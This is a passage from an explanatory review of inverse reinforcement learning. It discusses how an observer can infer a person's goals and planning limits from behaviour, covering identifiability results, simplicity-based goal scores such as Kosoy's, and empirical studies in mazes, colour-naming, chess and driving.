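A deadline can take the place of a second environment, because a person with a month left faces a different problem from a person with a day left. The same paper shows that one environment with a known end can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward for each action stays the same over time, the observer knows what the final outcome is worth, and different sequences of actions lead through the states in sufficiently varied ways. The student's policy on each day before the deadline could therefore reveal what they want, unless resting becomes less pleasant as the deadline approaches. If rewards may change over time, there is a free number for each state on each day, not just one for each state. Instead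 of assuming a constant reward, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the reward function that changes least often.

Behaviour doesn't reveal some preferences in any environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a negative result for exogenous variables, which are parts of the situation that the person can't influence. For example, if nothing the student does affects the weather, enjoying sunshine gives them no reason to act differently. If an assistant can't influence the weather either, it doesn't need to know that the student enjoys sunshine.

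A more serious limitation is that these theorems assume a uniform default. Any other default π₀ acts like an extra reward, as it did for the office worker, so two environments identify, up to a constant, only the sum

R(s, a) + (1/β) · log π₀(a|s).

If both terms stay the same across environments, adding more environments will never separate them, just as swapping the doors couldn't separate a habit of taking the lift from a liking for it.

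The observer can separate the reward from the default by assuming that the person cares only about which state they are in, not which action they take there, so that the reward is R(s). If we multiply the identified sum by β, exponentiate it and add up the results over the actions in a state, we get exp(βR(s)) up to a constant factor, because the default's probabilities add up to 1. This generalises the door example by attaching wants to places and habits to movements. The assumption excludes anyone who enjoys climbing stairs for its own sake, unless we count being on the stairs as a state.

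Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method that trains a classifier to tell a person's behaviour from a program's, makes the same assumption about rewards to separate them from potentials. Kang shows that even a perfectly trained classifier recovers only the logarithms of the person's choice probabilities, which an observer could have computed directly. Recovering an unambiguous reward from these also requires that actions have deterministic outcomes, that the states are sufficiently connected and visited, and that training reaches its exact optimum.

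### When the observer knows only a limit on the loss

An observer who doesn't know what form the costs take may still be willing to assume they are small. If no program costs over 7 pence more than the one the shopper ran, a bounded-optimal shopper loses at most 7 pence of reward per trip. Suppose the shopper cares only about value. Comparing tags in the first shop misses the better pack on 20 per cent of trips, so the better pack is worth at most 35 pence more to them. They might still want poor value, but comparing tags would then get them the wrong pack on 80 per cent of trips, so they could prefer the worse pack by at most 8.75 pence.

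Other people with the same wants can narrow the range further. If the shopper's partner, who divides on every trip, loses at most 2 pence, then v is at least −2. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) develop this method for any number of people who choose imperfectly. Each person's behaviour, with a stated limit on how far it falls short of optimal, gives a set of possible reward functions, and the observer keeps only those in every set. Adding a person never makes the remaining set larger, and definitely makes it smaller if that person does things nobody else did and their limit is small enough relative to how often they do them. Kim and colleagues also show that the observer can recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal even when nobody comes close to following it, if together the people observed rule out enough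 alternatives.

The limits have to be correct, and Kim and colleagues assume that they don't exclude the true reward. But to know how far someone falls short, we usually have to know what they wanted. A limit based on cost avoids this circularity if we can justify it independently, for example from how little time a division takes. Even then, it doesn't rule out that a shopper wants nothing, because a constant reward satisfies every limit.

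The table sets out what the main results need and what they leave undetermined.

| Result | What the observer knows | Assumption about cost | What the observer recovers | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplin and Dean | Value of every action in every situation; choice frequencies in several problems | Same cost function in every problem; depends only on what people learn | Whether optimal attention can explain the choices; limits on costs | Exact costs within the limits |
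| Krishnamurthy | Initial beliefs; choice frequencies in at least two environments | Same cost function in every environment | A set of reward and cost pairs | The choice within the set, including wanting nothing; scale |
| *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* | One part of the payoff; something that changes only the cost of information | Unit cost can vary, but not through the known payoff | Weights on payoffs; unit cost of information | Which person has which taste |
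| Magnac and Thesmar, as Kang presents them | Policy, rules of movement and discount in one environment | Uniform default, known β | Reward up to potential shaping | One number per state |
| The same with an anchor | Also the reward of one action in every state | Uniform default, known β | The whole reward function | Nothing, if the anchor is right |
| *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* | Policies in two sufficiently different environments | Uniform default, known β, the same in both | Reward up to a constant | The constant; with an unknown default, also habits tied to a state and action |
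| Kim and colleagues | Behaviour of several people with the same wants | No particular form; a limit on each person's loss | A set of reward functions that shrinks as people are added | The choice within the set, including wanting nothing |

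## Adding a preference for simple goals

Most of these results leave the observer with a set of reward functions, and an obvious way to choose among them is to take the simplest. A preference for simple explanations fails when the planner can be anything, but it might work better when the planner has to make good use of limited computation.

### Charging explanations for their running time

One way to account for computation is to measure an explanation by its running time as well as its length. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures in an appendix. Both start with the combined length of a program for the planner and a program for the reward function. One then adds the logarithm of the time it takes to run the planner on the reward function, and the other adds the time itself.

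The indifferent planner with a zero reward function does well on both measures. The planner doesn't use the reward function, so running it takes about as long as running the policy π.

The greedy planner with R_π, the reward for doing exactly what was done, looks slower. For each available action, it runs π to check whether the person would take that action, so with eight actions it runs π eight times. This adds only 3 bits on the logarithmic measure, but the increase could be large on the other measure. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this slowdown by assuming that a planner can read the reward function's code. A planner can then check whether the code has the form "run π and give 1 for its output". If so, it runs π once and copies the output, and otherwise it searches as usual. This planner gives the same answers as the greedy planner but takes little longer than π. Their Proposition 10,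 for which they only sketch a proof, states that the degenerate decompositions stay close to the simplest on both measures.

Running time doesn't help against the negated pair (−p, −R) either, because reversing two signs takes almost no time.

Another suggestion is to limit the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone. This fails because each degenerate decomposition has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three decompositions, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one can mix them to meet this requirement. In such a mixture, the student works and rests by reflex on weekdays, and at weekends wants to do exactly what they do.

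A time penalty does exclude some strange explanations. For example, a very short program might simulate whole universes until it found one where somebody had written down everything the student would do, and then copy the list. The penalty would exclude this program because it would be far too slow.

### Why a fast explanation is not a good use of time

A time penalty applies to the explanation, whereas bounded optimality is a claim about the person. Suppose someone spends ten minutes reading a phone contract when they could have compared headline prices in two. If an explanation has to reproduce the reading, the logarithmic measure adds about 2.3 bits to its penalty, whether the person wants a good contract, a bad one or nothing at all. Bounded optimality compares what the person gained by reading with what they would have gained by comparing prices, which depends on what they want.

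The penalty can even count against the bounded-optimal explanation, because finding a good program may take far longer than running it. Suppose a person's goal takes 100 bits to describe. The best program they can run for this goal takes 300 bits, and any shorter version would be too slow. An explanation made up of the goal and a search for the best program needs little more than 100 bits of description. But if the search has to try programs one by one, it may have to test about 2³⁰⁰ of them, which adds around 300 bits on the logarithmic measure. An explanation that contains the 300-bit program itself, and has the person run it by reflex, needs no search, so its total is about 100 bits lower than that of the bounded-optimal explanation.

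The sensible explanation ranks lower because the measure penalises it for a search that the person never did. Evolution and learning did most of that searching.

### Whether the sensible explanation could be the simplest

Without a time penalty, the degenerate decompositions are known only to be nearly as simple as the simplest explanation. The sensible decomposition might still be the simplest, if the shortest program for π represents what the student wants and how the student plans. A preference for simplicity would then narrowly favour it.

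Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the simplest. A defender of simplicity can accept most of their evidence without accepting the conjecture. The sensible explanation does contain information that π lacks, such as which choices are mistakes, but it doesn't follow that it is longer than the shortest program for π. For example, the shortest program that prints the first million square numbers contains a rule that also gives the next one, which isn't in the list. Nobody has found a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes, but physicists still rely on simplicity even though they haven't found a complete theory.

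A physical theory consists of laws and initial conditions that together produce the history of the universe. We could instead start from an empty universe and have a single law that lists everything that happens, or put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both alternatives can be written using the shortest description of the history, so both are nearly as simple as the simplest theory. The defender argues that if this doesn't stop physicists from relying on simplicity, it shouldn't stop anyone who studies people.

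The analogy fails in two ways. First, a law of physics applies at every moment, so we can observe the same law acting on many different conditions. A planner acts on a whole reward function, and we only ever see a person's planner act on one. Second, physicists can set up new conditions and see what happens, but nobody can give a person a different reward function to see how their behaviour changes.

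How we divide an explanation of behaviour into a planner and a reward function also matters more than how we divide a theory in physics. If a physicist adds two minus signs that cancel, the theory makes the same predictions and is just as useful. But an assistant uses the reward function without the person's planner, so a minus sign in the planner no longer cancels one in the reward function.

A more technical argument for the conjecture concerns mistakes. The sensible explanation implies, for every situation, how far the person's choice falls short of the best one. It must therefore be at least about as long as the shortest program that produces both the behaviour and this full record of mistakes. For the degenerate decompositions the record is trivial, since the person either never falls short or always does so by the same amount. The sensible explanation is therefore longer than the degenerate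 ones unless there is a short way to compute the record from the behaviour. Nobody has found one, which is some evidence that none exists.

But this argument doesn't settle the matter. If the shortest program for the behaviour already consists of a planner and a reward function, then the short way is to run the planner and compare each choice with the best one. So both sides rely on a guess about what the shortest program for human behaviour looks like. It may have many parts, none of which is clearly a planner or a reward function.

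Bounded optimality makes the defender's guess more plausible. If people are close to bounded-optimal, their goals and limits together could be a short description of what they do, including their biases. The assumption also excludes the negated planner, but it doesn't exclude R_π. R_π can be written as "reward whatever the best program for this goal would do", which is only a few instructions longer than the goal itself, so a preference for simplicity favours the sensible goal by only a few bits.

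### Giving credit for what is hard to do

We could widen that lead by giving a goal credit for the skill it explains. Kosoy (2023) proposes something like this in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, as part of a research programme on the mathematics of intelligent agents. She accepts that every policy is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly that policy but, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann, argues that we can infer a goal from behaviour alone.

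Her goals are utility functions, written U, which give every possible history a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of the proposal, the observer knows what the agent believes about its environment before it observes anything. The score of a goal is then

K(π′) − K(U),

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and π′ is the simplest policy that achieves U at least as well, on average, as the observed policy π. The first term is large if the goal is hard to achieve as well as the agent does. The second is large if the goal takes many bits to state. The candidates for what the agent wants are the goals with the highest score, or close to it.

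Kosoy also considers a version in which the first term measures how rarely a randomly chosen program does as well as the agent. If one program in 2³⁰⁰ does, the term counts 300 bits in the goal's favour. She slightly prefers the version that uses the simplest policy.

Suppose that a person's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, quirks included, and that a 300-bit policy would serve their actual goal equally well.

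| What the person wants, on this account | Bits in the simplest policy that does as well | Bits needed to state the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensible goal | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Exactly what they did | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The opposite of the sensible goal | 5 | 101 | −96 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The goal of doing exactly what the person did gets 1,000 bits of credit, because only the person's own policy achieves it, but stating that goal also takes 1,000 bits. The opposite goal scores badly because the person is so poor at achieving it that almost any program does as well. Wanting nothing is easy to state, but it gets no credit because every program achieves it. The measure therefore deals with all the degenerate reward functions at once, and it requires only that the person's performance be hard to match, not that it be optimal.

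The 300 in the first row assumes a limit on how long programs can run. Without that limit, a much shorter program would be enough. It would state the goal in 100 bits, simulate every policy and follow the best one. If the instructions for doing this, including a description of the environment, take 50 bits, then a 150-bit program does at least as well as the person. The score falls from 200 to at most 50, and no other goal could score above 50, however skilfully the person pursued it.

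Kosoy's formula avoids the problem without limiting running time, because its agent faces such a wide range of possible environments, including every computable one, that no program can work out the best policy. For people, limited time could prevent the problem instead. Nobody can try every policy in their head, so counting only programs in M excludes the 150-bit program, and the score can remain 200. The score then measures how much the person knows about how to get what they want, beyond knowing what they want. Kosoy expects to have to adapt the formula to limited computation but hasn't yet done so.

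The best argument for combining the two assumptions is that a preference for simple goals keeps the observer from copying the behaviour into the goal, while limited computation means that a person has to use some of their computing capacity to work out what to do from the goal.

### Mistaking a shortcut for a goal

The combination can still choose the wrong goal. In the first shop, the shopper always takes the pack of rice with the lower price tag, and that pack is better value on 80 per cent of trips. Suppose a program for comparing tags takes 20 bits and one for working out the price per kilo takes 35. Suppose also that the goal "get the lower tag" takes 15 bits to state and "get good value" takes 25.

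For both goals, the simplest program that does as well as the shopper is the one that compares tags. Wanting the lower tag therefore scores 20 − 15 = 5, and wanting good value scores 20 − 25 = −5. The observer concludes that the shopper wants low tags, even if the shopper wants good value but finds division too much trouble.

This mistake is likely to be common, because bounded-optimal people use shortcuts constantly, and the cue a shortcut relies on is usually easier to describe than the goal it serves. An observer who prefers simple goals will therefore tend to mistake the shortcut for the goal. Suppose someone gives to charity in public and never checks where the money goes. "Wants to look generous" is a simpler explanation than "wants to help the poor but has no time to find out how". It may well be true, but its simplicity isn't much evidence for it, because a busy person who cared about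 the poor might behave in the same way.

A second environment helps more. In the second shop, tags are no guide to value, and the shopper divides. If they visit the two shops equally often, they get the better pack on 90 per cent of trips and the lower tag on 75 per cent. Comparing tags everywhere would get the better pack on only 65 per cent of trips, so the simplest program that matches the shopper on value now divides everywhere. The goal of good value scores 35 − 25 = 10. The goal of low tags still scores 5, because comparing tags still gets the lower tag at least as often as the shopper does. The order of the two goals has reversed because the shopper behaves differently in the second shop, not because we preferred simple goals.

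### Whose language measures the length

These scores also depend on the language we use to measure length. A language with a short word for price per kilo might state "get good value" in 10 bits and the dividing program in 20. In the first shop, wanting good value would then score 10 and wanting the lower tag would still score 5. The observer would reach the right answer there, but only because somebody had chosen a language with that short word.

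The same problem affects simplicity priors in general. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses a well-known prediction method that uses such a prior. The starting probabilities depend on the choice of a universal machine, which plays the role of the language, but the probabilities from different choices converge as data accumulate. This is reassuring for prediction but less so for inferring goals, because more data can't separate two goals that imply the same behaviour.

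Legg and Hutter's earlier measure of intelligence scores a policy by its average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that this measure is entirely subjective, because the choice of machine decides the result. Kosoy gives this dependence as one of her reasons for proposing a new measure. Her full version searches for the agent's beliefs as well as its goal, and she says that changing the machine hardly affects the agent's best score. When the observer fixes the beliefs in advance, this is true only of changing the language used to measure length.

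A stable score doesn't guarantee a stable goal, though. Suppose changing the language changes no length by more than k bits. Comparing two goals involves four lengths, so one goal's lead over another can change by up to 4k. A lead of 200 bits is safe if k is below 50, but the shopper's lead of 10 bits is safe only if k is below 2.5. Kosoy hopes the goal will be stable when the policy is strongly agent-like, but she hasn't proved it. She doesn't expect a stable answer for a rock, which has no goal to find.

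### If what people want is complicated

The measure could also fail because human goals take too many bits to state. Armstrong and Mindermann cite writers in computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics who argue that human values are complex. A goal that takes 10,000 bits to describe scores above zero only if matching the person's success at it takes a program of more than 10,000 bits. Otherwise, the goal of wanting nothing scores higher.

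A goal with a high score may still leave out some of what a person values. Suppose that including kindness to strangers adds 200 bits to the description of a goal, but only 150 bits to the simplest program that does as well as the person. Leaving kindness out then raises the score by 50. Wants that people seldom get to act on are especially likely to be left out, and an assistant that used the simplified goal might act against them.

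Complicated goals don't require a complicated normative assumption, however. A rule could search an agent's code for one part that assigns a number to every history and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If the rule finds both and can check that they produce the agent's choices, it returns the first part as the reward function. The rule is short, but the reward function it returns can be of any length. It would find nothing in a human brain, whose parts aren't so neatly separated, and no such rule can work on all code. But it shows that a short assumption can identify a long reward function if it specifies where to find the function instead of penalising its complexity. Bounded optimality is also short to state, although the observer still has to specify M and c.

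### Whether even an ideal agent has only one goal

Kosoy looked for a uniqueness theorem in the easiest case, an ideal agent whose score is infinite. She conjectured that if a policy is optimal for two computable goals, then the goals agree locally, meaning that in the neighbourhood of any possible history, one goal is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This would be enough for an assistant to compare nearby outcomes, including gambles among them.

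In a later note she acknowledges that the conjecture is false as stated. Given any goal and an action that the ideal agent never takes, we can change the goal so that every history after that action is worth 0. The agent already avoided the action, and this change can't make it more attractive, so the agent's policy is still optimal. But the two goals can assign completely different values to what happens after the action.

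Kosoy has suggested several repairs. One is to let goals depend only on what the agent observes, not on what it does. Another is to compare goals only on histories the policy can produce, though she doubts this would be enough for an assistant that has to outperform the person, because such an assistant might do things the person never would. A third is to require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take, but it isn't clear how to extend this to agents with a finite score.

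The first repair doesn't work by itself. Imagine someone who cares only about how many days in a row they stay off cigarettes, counting from today. On one account, a run of k days is worth 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, and on another it is worth 1 − 3⁻ᵏ. Under either account they should do whatever is most likely to keep the run going. But suppose they could have one day for certain or a 70 per cent chance of two days and otherwise none. The first account favours the gamble, with 0.525 against 0.5, and the second favours the certain day, with 0.667 against 0.622. If such choices never come up, no behaviour will show which account is right. (The policy in this example is too simple to have an infinite score, so a repaired conjecture that insisted on one could still be true.)

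People are not ideal agents, and Kosoy presumes that an observer can infer a goal more or less perfectly only when the agent is close to ideal. But an ideal agent needs no help, and for a less capable one, errors in the inferred goal may cancel out the benefit of the assistant's help. Her preferred solution is to give the assistant better hardware, so that it can run computations that the person can't, or run them sooner. This suits a bounded-optimal person well, since they lack only computation.

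This is still a plan. The formula has no version for agents with limited computation, and there is no theorem on how close the highest-scoring goal is to the true one when the score is finite. Kosoy's later review of the agenda lists new work on quantum mechanics, bargaining between agents and the running time of simple machines, but no results on this measure.

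## Studies that infer goals and limits together

Kosoy's formula doesn't yet cover agents with limited computation, but several research groups have written programs that infer the goals or the limits of agents who plan imperfectly. Most of these groups make the task easier by specifying either the goal or the limits and having the program infer the other. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas designed a method that infers both at once.

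### Treating a limit as a search that stops early

In the model that Jacob and colleagues use, a person searches for a good action for a certain number of steps and then acts on what they have found so far. The number of steps is the person's budget, b. The observer doesn't know b, so the probability of an action a in a state s is an average over possible budgets:

P(a | s, R) = the sum, over all budgets b, of P(b) · P(a | s, R, b).

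The program looks for the reward function R and the budget probabilities P(b) that together make the observed actions most likely.

For example, the agent in their drawing goes to the orange star in an easy maze but to the blue one when orange is harder to find. The table compares four explanations that the observer considers equally likely beforehand. Each predicts the agent's choice correctly nine times in ten.

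| Explanation | Orange in the easy maze | Blue in the harder maze | Both | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers orange, searches briefly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 75% |
| Prefers orange, searches for a long time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 8.3% |
| Prefers blue, searches briefly | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 8.3% |
| Prefers blue, searches for a long time | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 8.3% |

The agent probably prefers orange and probably searches only briefly (83 per cent each). An observer who assumed that every agent searches for a long time would have only two of these explanations left, and would think the agent equally likely to prefer orange or blue.

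Running a separate search for every possible budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop after any step. A 20-step search includes every shorter search, so one run gives the predicted action for every budget up to 20 steps.

They first tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits. Each agent had a budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20, which determined how many moves ahead it looked. It used a formula based on the reward and distance of each exit to judge the positions it could reach, then chose a move partly at random, favouring those that looked better. They gave the program the search method and the formula, and it had to infer the rewards and the budgets.

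In positions it had not seen before, the program predicted the agent's next move correctly 44 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann model, which infers how noisy each agent is but not how far ahead it looks, was right 20 per cent of the time. Models that assumed a search depth of 20 or 0 for every agent were right 16 and 5 per cent of the time, respectively. With four possible moves, random guesses would be right about 25 per cent of the time, and Jacob and colleagues don't explain why all three of these models did worse than that.

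The simulated agents also followed the same model that the program was fitting. This is a sensible check that the method works under ideal conditions, but it can't show that people plan this way, or how well the method works if they don't.

The program recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues take this to suggest that its remaining errors came entirely from the rewards it inferred. If they are right, the program inferred how far the agents looked ahead much more accurately than what they wanted. But the agents chose partly at random, so even an observer who knew every reward and budget would have mispredicted some moves, and Jacob and colleagues give no score for such an observer. They also don't report how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, although they set those themselves, and their test of "predicting rewards" compares budgets instead.

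The formula may have made some rewards hard to infer. It weights each exit by exp(−distance × reward). If two exits are both worth 1, an exit 10 moves away gets about 0.03 per cent of the weight of an exit 2 moves away. An agent that looks only a move or two ahead behaves almost the same whether the distant exit is worth 1 or 5.

### Naming colours and playing chess

Jacob and colleagues then studied people playing a colour-naming game, in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. "Purple" is a poor description if two of the colours are purplish, so a speaker might call the bluer one "blue". Here the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A speaker with no budget uses words literally, and a speaker with a budget of one considers how a literal listener would interpret them.

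The game assigned the speaker a colour to get the listener to pick, and the researchers knew which colour it was, so this experiment did test whether the program could recover real people's goals. With a separate budget distribution for each skill level, the program identified the right colour 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 per cent for a model with inferred noise and 83.3 per cent for a model that took every description literally. When the researchers grouped rounds by difficulty instead, the program with inferred budgets scored 82.7 per cent, slightly worse than the literal model.

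Knowing the speakers' limits therefore hardly helped to infer their goals, perhaps because the literal model already had access to all three colours. The inferred budgets were still plausible. The weakest players seemed to use words literally, while stronger players sometimes reasoned about the listener, but only in the hardest rounds.

Jacob and colleagues assumed that every chess player wants to win. They trained a network on about 6 million moves from online games to judge positions and suggest likely moves. They then kept the network fixed and used a smaller set of games to infer how many positions players examine before moving. The inferred number rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as one would expect.

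The model allows only one goal, so it can't attribute a weak move to a different one. A player who is letting a child win may therefore look like one who isn't searching very far. An observer who didn't know the goal would have to infer from the same games both how far the player looked and whether they were trying to win.

### Drivers who overlook ice

People can also plan badly because they don't notice something. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who first chooses which objects on the road to consider and then plans as if nothing else were there. Considering an object takes one unit of attention, which is usually worthwhile for a car in the overtaking lane but not for one parked beside the road.

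Habits also affect what a driver attends to. For instance, someone who learned to drive in southern California might tend to ignore ice. Banerjee and colleagues give each kind of object a weight that represents the driver's habit of attending to or ignoring it. They call the problem of inferring these weights from the person's driving "attention-aware inverse planning".

The researchers gave the program the drivers' exact rewards. In a simple grid world, drivers gained 100 points for reaching the destination, and lost 100 for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a cone. Ice carried no penalty, but it made the car slip sideways 40 per cent of the time. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits of attention, each making 125 trips across 25 scenarios. The program accurately recovered the weights describing how readily drivers attended to ice and cones, but did worse on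 the weight for parked cars. Crashes are so heavily penalised that drivers attend to a parked car in their way whatever their habits, which makes this habit hard to infer from their behaviour. More generally, if people compensate for their limits when the stakes are high, those limits will be hard to infer from high-stakes choices.

Banerjee and colleagues also examined what happens if an observer assumes that drivers notice everything. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice. The observer knew the true rewards but could add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the driver's noise and discount rate. The best explanation of this kind predicted a much more erratic driver than the simulated one, who sometimes failed to reach the destination. It also predicted that the driver would mostly use one of two ice patches, whereas the simulated driver used both about equally.

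The observer could have noticed from the poor fit that something was wrong. But the fit was poor partly because the observer could add only a few bonuses. With a separate reward for every move in every square, the observer could have matched how often the driver made each move, and would have seen no sign of a problem.

In a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The other vehicles followed their recorded routes, while a trained program drove the car whose attention the researchers were inferring. They recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. They leave testing on human drivers and inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

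### Earlier methods and their successors

Researchers have worked on parts of this problem for at least a decade. In 2016, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman studied how to infer the preferences of agents who discount the future roughly hyperbolically (described in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Such an agent can plan to work tomorrow but then rest when tomorrow comes. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed a method for inferring the goals of agents who plan a little, act, and plan again. Alanqary and colleagues (2021) extended it to agents who may also confuse similar goals or make mistakes when carrying out a plan.

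*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) applies the method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to a game in which players search for an amulet and can learn by watching one another. The model infers other players' goals and beliefs, but the researchers set the noise level and the cost of each action in advance instead of fitting them to what people did.

In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) instead fix the rewards and infer how far ahead an agent plans and how much it can remember. They infer these limits from both the information the agent uncovers and its final choice. They look for the task that would reveal most about the limits, as measured by expected information gain, which is the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty.

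The task limits what we can learn about how far ahead someone plans. Suppose a person is equally likely to look one, two or three moves ahead. Identifying which takes 1.58 bits of information. In a maze where every route is only two moves long, looking two moves ahead leads to the same behaviour as looking three ahead, so we could gain at most 0.92 bits however often we watched them. Dubey and colleagues find that no single task is best for every purpose.

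The table compares the studies that infer a limit.

| Study | What the program infers | What the researchers fix | Whether they know the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues, mazes | Rewards of five exits; budgets | Search method; formula for judging positions | Yes, they set it |
| Jacob and colleagues, colours | The intended colour; budgets | The three options; the form of reasoning | Yes, the game assigned it |
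| Jacob and colleagues, chess | Budgets | The goal of winning; search method | They assume it |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Habits of attention | All rewards; the cost of attention | Yes, they set it |
| Dubey and colleagues | Planning depth; memory | All rewards; the cost of uncovering information | Yes, they set it |

Only the maze study asks a program to find several unknown rewards along with unknown limits.

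### Good predictions from the wrong goal

A model can predict what people will do without representing what they want. In chess, a network that imitated human moves without searching for a way to win predicted the next move correctly 42.1 per cent of the time. Jacob and colleagues raised this to 44.2 per cent by modelling players as searching for winning moves, with inferred search budgets for players of different strengths. Because the improvement was only about two percentage points, a model with the wrong goal could still predict well.

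This doesn't matter if we only want to copy someone's behaviour, but an assistant that acts on the inferred goal can do harm even if every prediction was right. In Shah and colleagues' earlier simulations, good predictions and useful rewards did not always go together.

The chess model inferred larger search budgets for players with more time, even though this relationship wasn't built into it. That is better evidence than prediction alone that the budget measures something real about the players, but it doesn't test the goal, which was the same for everyone.

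Researchers can test whether a program has found the right goal only if they know the goal from some other source. They should then ask how much the person would lose if an assistant acted on the inferred goal. Suppose three exits are worth 10, 9 and 1 to someone. If the program infers 20, 18 and 2, its estimates are far off, but an assistant using them would still send the person to the best exit. Estimates of 9.4, 9.5 and 1 are much closer, but the assistant would choose the second exit and the person would lose 1.

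### A planner model that is nearly right

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

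For example, suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20.13 degrees. In the observer's model, people who like warmth choose settings near this one with a probability density of 0.10 per degree, and people who like cool rooms do so with a density of 0.05, so the observer infers that this person likes warmth. But suppose that people who like cool rooms actually choose settings within 0.0005 degrees of 20.13 with a density of 1 per degree. The observer's model is wrong about only around one in a thousand of their choices. Yet they are ten times as likely as people who like warmth to choose the setting that the observer saw.

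Hong and colleagues regard such cases as contrived, because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the actions in the data. They also prove a more encouraging result. If θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ for the inferred ones, then, under certain conditions,

the average of ‖θ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × the average divergence between the person's policy and the model's.

The divergence is again Kullback–Leibler, measured in the situations the person encounters. The number c is larger when choice probabilities respond more sharply to changes in the reward. A better planner model then guarantees a smaller maximum error.

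The main condition is that choice probabilities respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. The rice shopper also violates it, because their choices don't change as the value of the better pack rises from 10 to 20 pence, and then they suddenly start dividing. Bounded-optimal people with few programs to choose from will often behave like this.

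Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be weak. For a person whose discount γ* differs from the observer's assumed γ, Hong and colleagues show that the average divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ*| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ*)].

With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and discounts of 0.95 and 0.90, the limit comes to 100. A model could satisfy it while giving the person's usual action a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰.

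In their experiments, the errors were much smaller than this. The unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of a landing pad in a game about landing a spacecraft. Ten people played the game, often misjudging gravity and crashing, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. As the researchers mixed more of this policy into the observer's model, the inferred position moved closer to the true one. They knew where the pad was, so this was a real test of recovery. But it involved only one unknown number, and the theory behind it assumes that the data identify a unique reward function.

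*Human irrationality* (2021) compares an observer who knows exactly how a simulated person is irrational with one who always assumes Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong model made the inferred rewards far less accurate than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who sees at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a better one is out of sight. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

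### Which errors a model can tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which mistakes about the planner are harmless when any reward function is possible. Suppose the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality and only needs a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The inference succeeds for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions more often than any others, whatever the pattern of their mistakes.

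This covers people who are merely careless, but it doesn't cover the mistakes that bounded optimality is supposed to explain, because someone with limited computation may choose the wrong action most of the time. For example, a chess player might usually miss a win in twelve moves, and the shopper takes the worse-value pack whenever it has the lower price tag.

If the observer needs to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best ones, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a mistaken noise level, β. A mistake about β changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not their order. A model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any mistakes.

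Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then ask whether a nearly correct planner gives nearly correct rewards. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where the distance is 0 when both rank every policy in the same order. The overall size of the rewards doesn't affect this distance. They prove that no continuous planner model can guarantee a distance below 1, however small the error in the policy.

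One reason is that people who are almost indifferent behave almost alike. Someone who chooses tea 50.1 per cent of the time and someone who chooses it 49.9 per cent of the time have opposite preferences under the Boltzmann model. A tiny error can turn one preference into the other, which is the largest possible mistake on this scale. If the person really is almost indifferent, the mistake matters very little to them, so the theorem sounds worse than it is. But someone who cares a great deal and chooses very carelessly would also choose tea about half the time, and for that person the mistake could matter a lot.

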